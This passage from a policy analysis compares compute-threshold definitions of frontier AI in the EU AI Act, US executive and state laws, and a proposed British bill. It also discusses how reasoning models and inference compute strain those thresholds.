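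The estimates may also exaggerate what a small developer can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured gain may come from the growth of training runs rather than from a steady supply of new ideas, so some improvements may mainly help developers with large budgets. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether efficiency improved at the same rate for runs of every size, so they assumed that it did.

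Although some efficient models fall below a fixed threshold, more models exceed it as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 81 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. A rule that ministers had designed for a handful of companies could therefore cover many models well behind the leading ones.

Regulators therefore have to decide whether the threshold should cover a fixed level of capability, which requires lowering it over time, or only the leading models. Covering only the leading models requires raising it, because training compute for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Halving a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP every year for three years gives 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, while multiplying it by 5 every year gives 1.25 × 10<sup>28</sup>,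 a thousand times as much. The government's phrase "today's most advanced models" fits either policy, depending on whether "today" means the date the definition was written or the date it is applied.

Legislators made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The unit later stopped being a useful measure, and LawAI reports that the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

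### Tests that became law or official rules

The European Union has come closest to giving the British definition legal force. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model can count as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". Recital 111 defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in" the leading general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the definition comes from Article 3(64), so it is part of the operative law and not just an explanatory note.

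The word "recorded" improves on the British "present in" because it appears to exclude abilities nobody has yet found. But the European wording still does not define how to measure whether a model's capabilities match those recorded. Lawmakers made it workable by presuming that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

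The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Providers can know this in advance because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute beforehand. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can use the notification to argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

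The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its data, autonomy, tools and users. In the text of the Act that Mishcon de Reya publishes, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The law thus combines a relative definition, a test of reach and a compute threshold, and allows exceptions both above and below that threshold.

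This depends on officials keeping the figure up to date. The European Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the 27 July 2026 version of its *Article 51* still gave 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" by the danger it posed. The definition covered models that performed very well at tasks posing serious security risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model. But companies initially had to report under a simpler test based on the amount of computation used in training. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department was to replace these figures with its own conditions and update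 them regularly.

A model for designing proteins might need far less compute than a chatbot to become dangerous. The lower biological threshold addressed this problem, which British officials had recognised when they included dangerous narrow AI in the summit's scope. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

In May 2024, California's Senate passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or with enough compute that one could expect them to perform as well as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model from 2024. The second test would have covered later models that reached this performance with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the second test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted cheaper models even if they used more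 than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The governor vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, has a simpler definition. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law applies to developers who have "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a company comes under it when it starts a qualifying training run, not when it releases the model. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

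New York's RAISE Act has moved towards the same approach. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version required 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of compute, but also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. The amended Act drops the cost test and the distillation rule, and identifies large developers by revenue instead of spending on compute. The new rule is simpler, but a cheap distilled model that can do much of what a frontier model can may now fall outside it.

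| Law or order | Main test | Route for models below the compute threshold | Test of the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The Commission can designate them | None, though a model's reach can count | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for mainly biological data | None until the Commerce Department set new conditions | None | Revoked |
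| California's SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | None in the definition | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | None since the amendment | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Companies can tell more easily whether they are covered under the two American state laws. The European law can cover more of the models that might matter, but it gives officials more discretion over companies. Britain's wording is nearly the same as the EU's, so applying it would require a similar system.

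### Whether training compute still tracks capability

All these thresholds come from a period when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, the leading developers have also relied on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models need extra training after pretraining, and they use more inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model) each time they answer a question.

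Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that a shift away from pretraining could undermine laws based on the size of training runs. If companies ran out of good training data, pretraining would stop producing large gains. More developers could then catch up with the leaders, and progress would come from sources that regulators find harder to track. Caputo added that the promised British bill would need a trigger and would face the same problem.

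The laws already deal with part of this problem, because a company can't avoid them by moving compute from pretraining to a later stage of training. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts all the compute that developers use to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the New York and California thresholds also include later training.

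Inference compute is the larger gap. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that no existing threshold covers it. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. The second model would be below every general threshold in the table. Ansari also describes Britain as working around "comparable benchmarks", but the February 2024 response gives no figure.

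Extra inference doesn't help every model equally. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase, because developers must train models to use the extra time well. The paper therefore suggests keeping the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup>, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

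That would close much of the gap, but it would also make the class much larger. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model, so the lower threshold might soon become the normal one. It would cover more models than the 165 that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2028.

A threshold for inference compute would be harder to apply before training, because the amount used depends on what customers later choose to spend. The same model could fall below the threshold when answering a student's question and above it when working on a company's research project. A regulator could avoid this by testing every model with a stated inference budget, but it would then have to decide how large that budget should be.

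A very large training run is still good evidence that a model may be near the frontier. Ho and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute still brought a roughly similar gain in capability, and in early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described continued rapid growth in the largest training runs. However, a smaller run is now much weaker evidence that a model is not near the frontier.

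This is a reason to use a threshold to bring models under a law, as the EU does, rather than to exempt every model below it. Anderljung's group had suggested a blanket exemption below about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reassure small and academic developers. That was reasonable in 2023, when none of the leading models had used much more than half that amount, but it would be risky in a law meant to last.

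### What Britain would have to decide

Parliament could keep the government's 2023 wording as a general principle, but it would have to define almost every phrase. EU law and guidance offer possible definitions, though not all would suit Britain.

| British wording | What the law would have to settle | The EU's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "general-purpose" | How broad a model must be | As a guide, over 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text |
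| "match or exceed" | A measure, a margin and somebody to decide | A presumption above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which the provider can challenge |
| "capabilities present in" | Whether undiscovered abilities count | Capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models |
| "today's" | A fixed date or a schedule for updates | The Commission amends the threshold when necessary |
| "models" | When a modified model becomes a new one | As a guide, when the modification takes over a third of the original training compute |

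Copying the EU's guidance would change the British definition. An image generator such as DALL·E 3 could count as general-purpose if its developer had used enough compute, whereas DSIT excluded it as too narrow. The guidance also sets a high threshold for modifications. A firm that retrained a model built with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could add almost 10<sup>25</sup> before it took on a provider's duties. This exempts many small businesses, but also the cheap, effective fine-tuning that DSIT had described in 2023.

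The choice of date would matter most because it determines whether ministers would lower or raise the compute threshold over time. Lowering it would gradually bring in many more companies than the "handful" in Labour's manifesto. Parliament could use a moving threshold for early notice of new training runs and a fixed list of dangerous capabilities for duties that apply once developers have tested their models. This would use each test where it works best, but companies would have to deal with two definitions.

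Someone would also need the power to update the figures. Ministers could do this faster through secondary legislation than Parliament could by passing a new Act, but businesses might fear that ministers would keep widening the law. Parliament could limit that power by naming the factors ministers must consider and requiring regular reviews. AISI has the expertise to advise whether one model matches another. However, the government said in its 2024 response that AISI was not a regulator, and a company might be less willing to give AISI early access if the findings could trigger legal duties.

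Finally, the law would have to say when a model stops being frontier AI. If the test compared models with the most advanced ones of the day, a developer's duties could end because a competitor had released something better. The developer might then stop reporting incidents or guarding the trained model against theft, even though thousands of customers still used it. Parliament could prevent this by keeping those duties in place until the developer showed that the model was safe or withdrew it. Withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve little, though, because people could keep using the copies they had downloaded.
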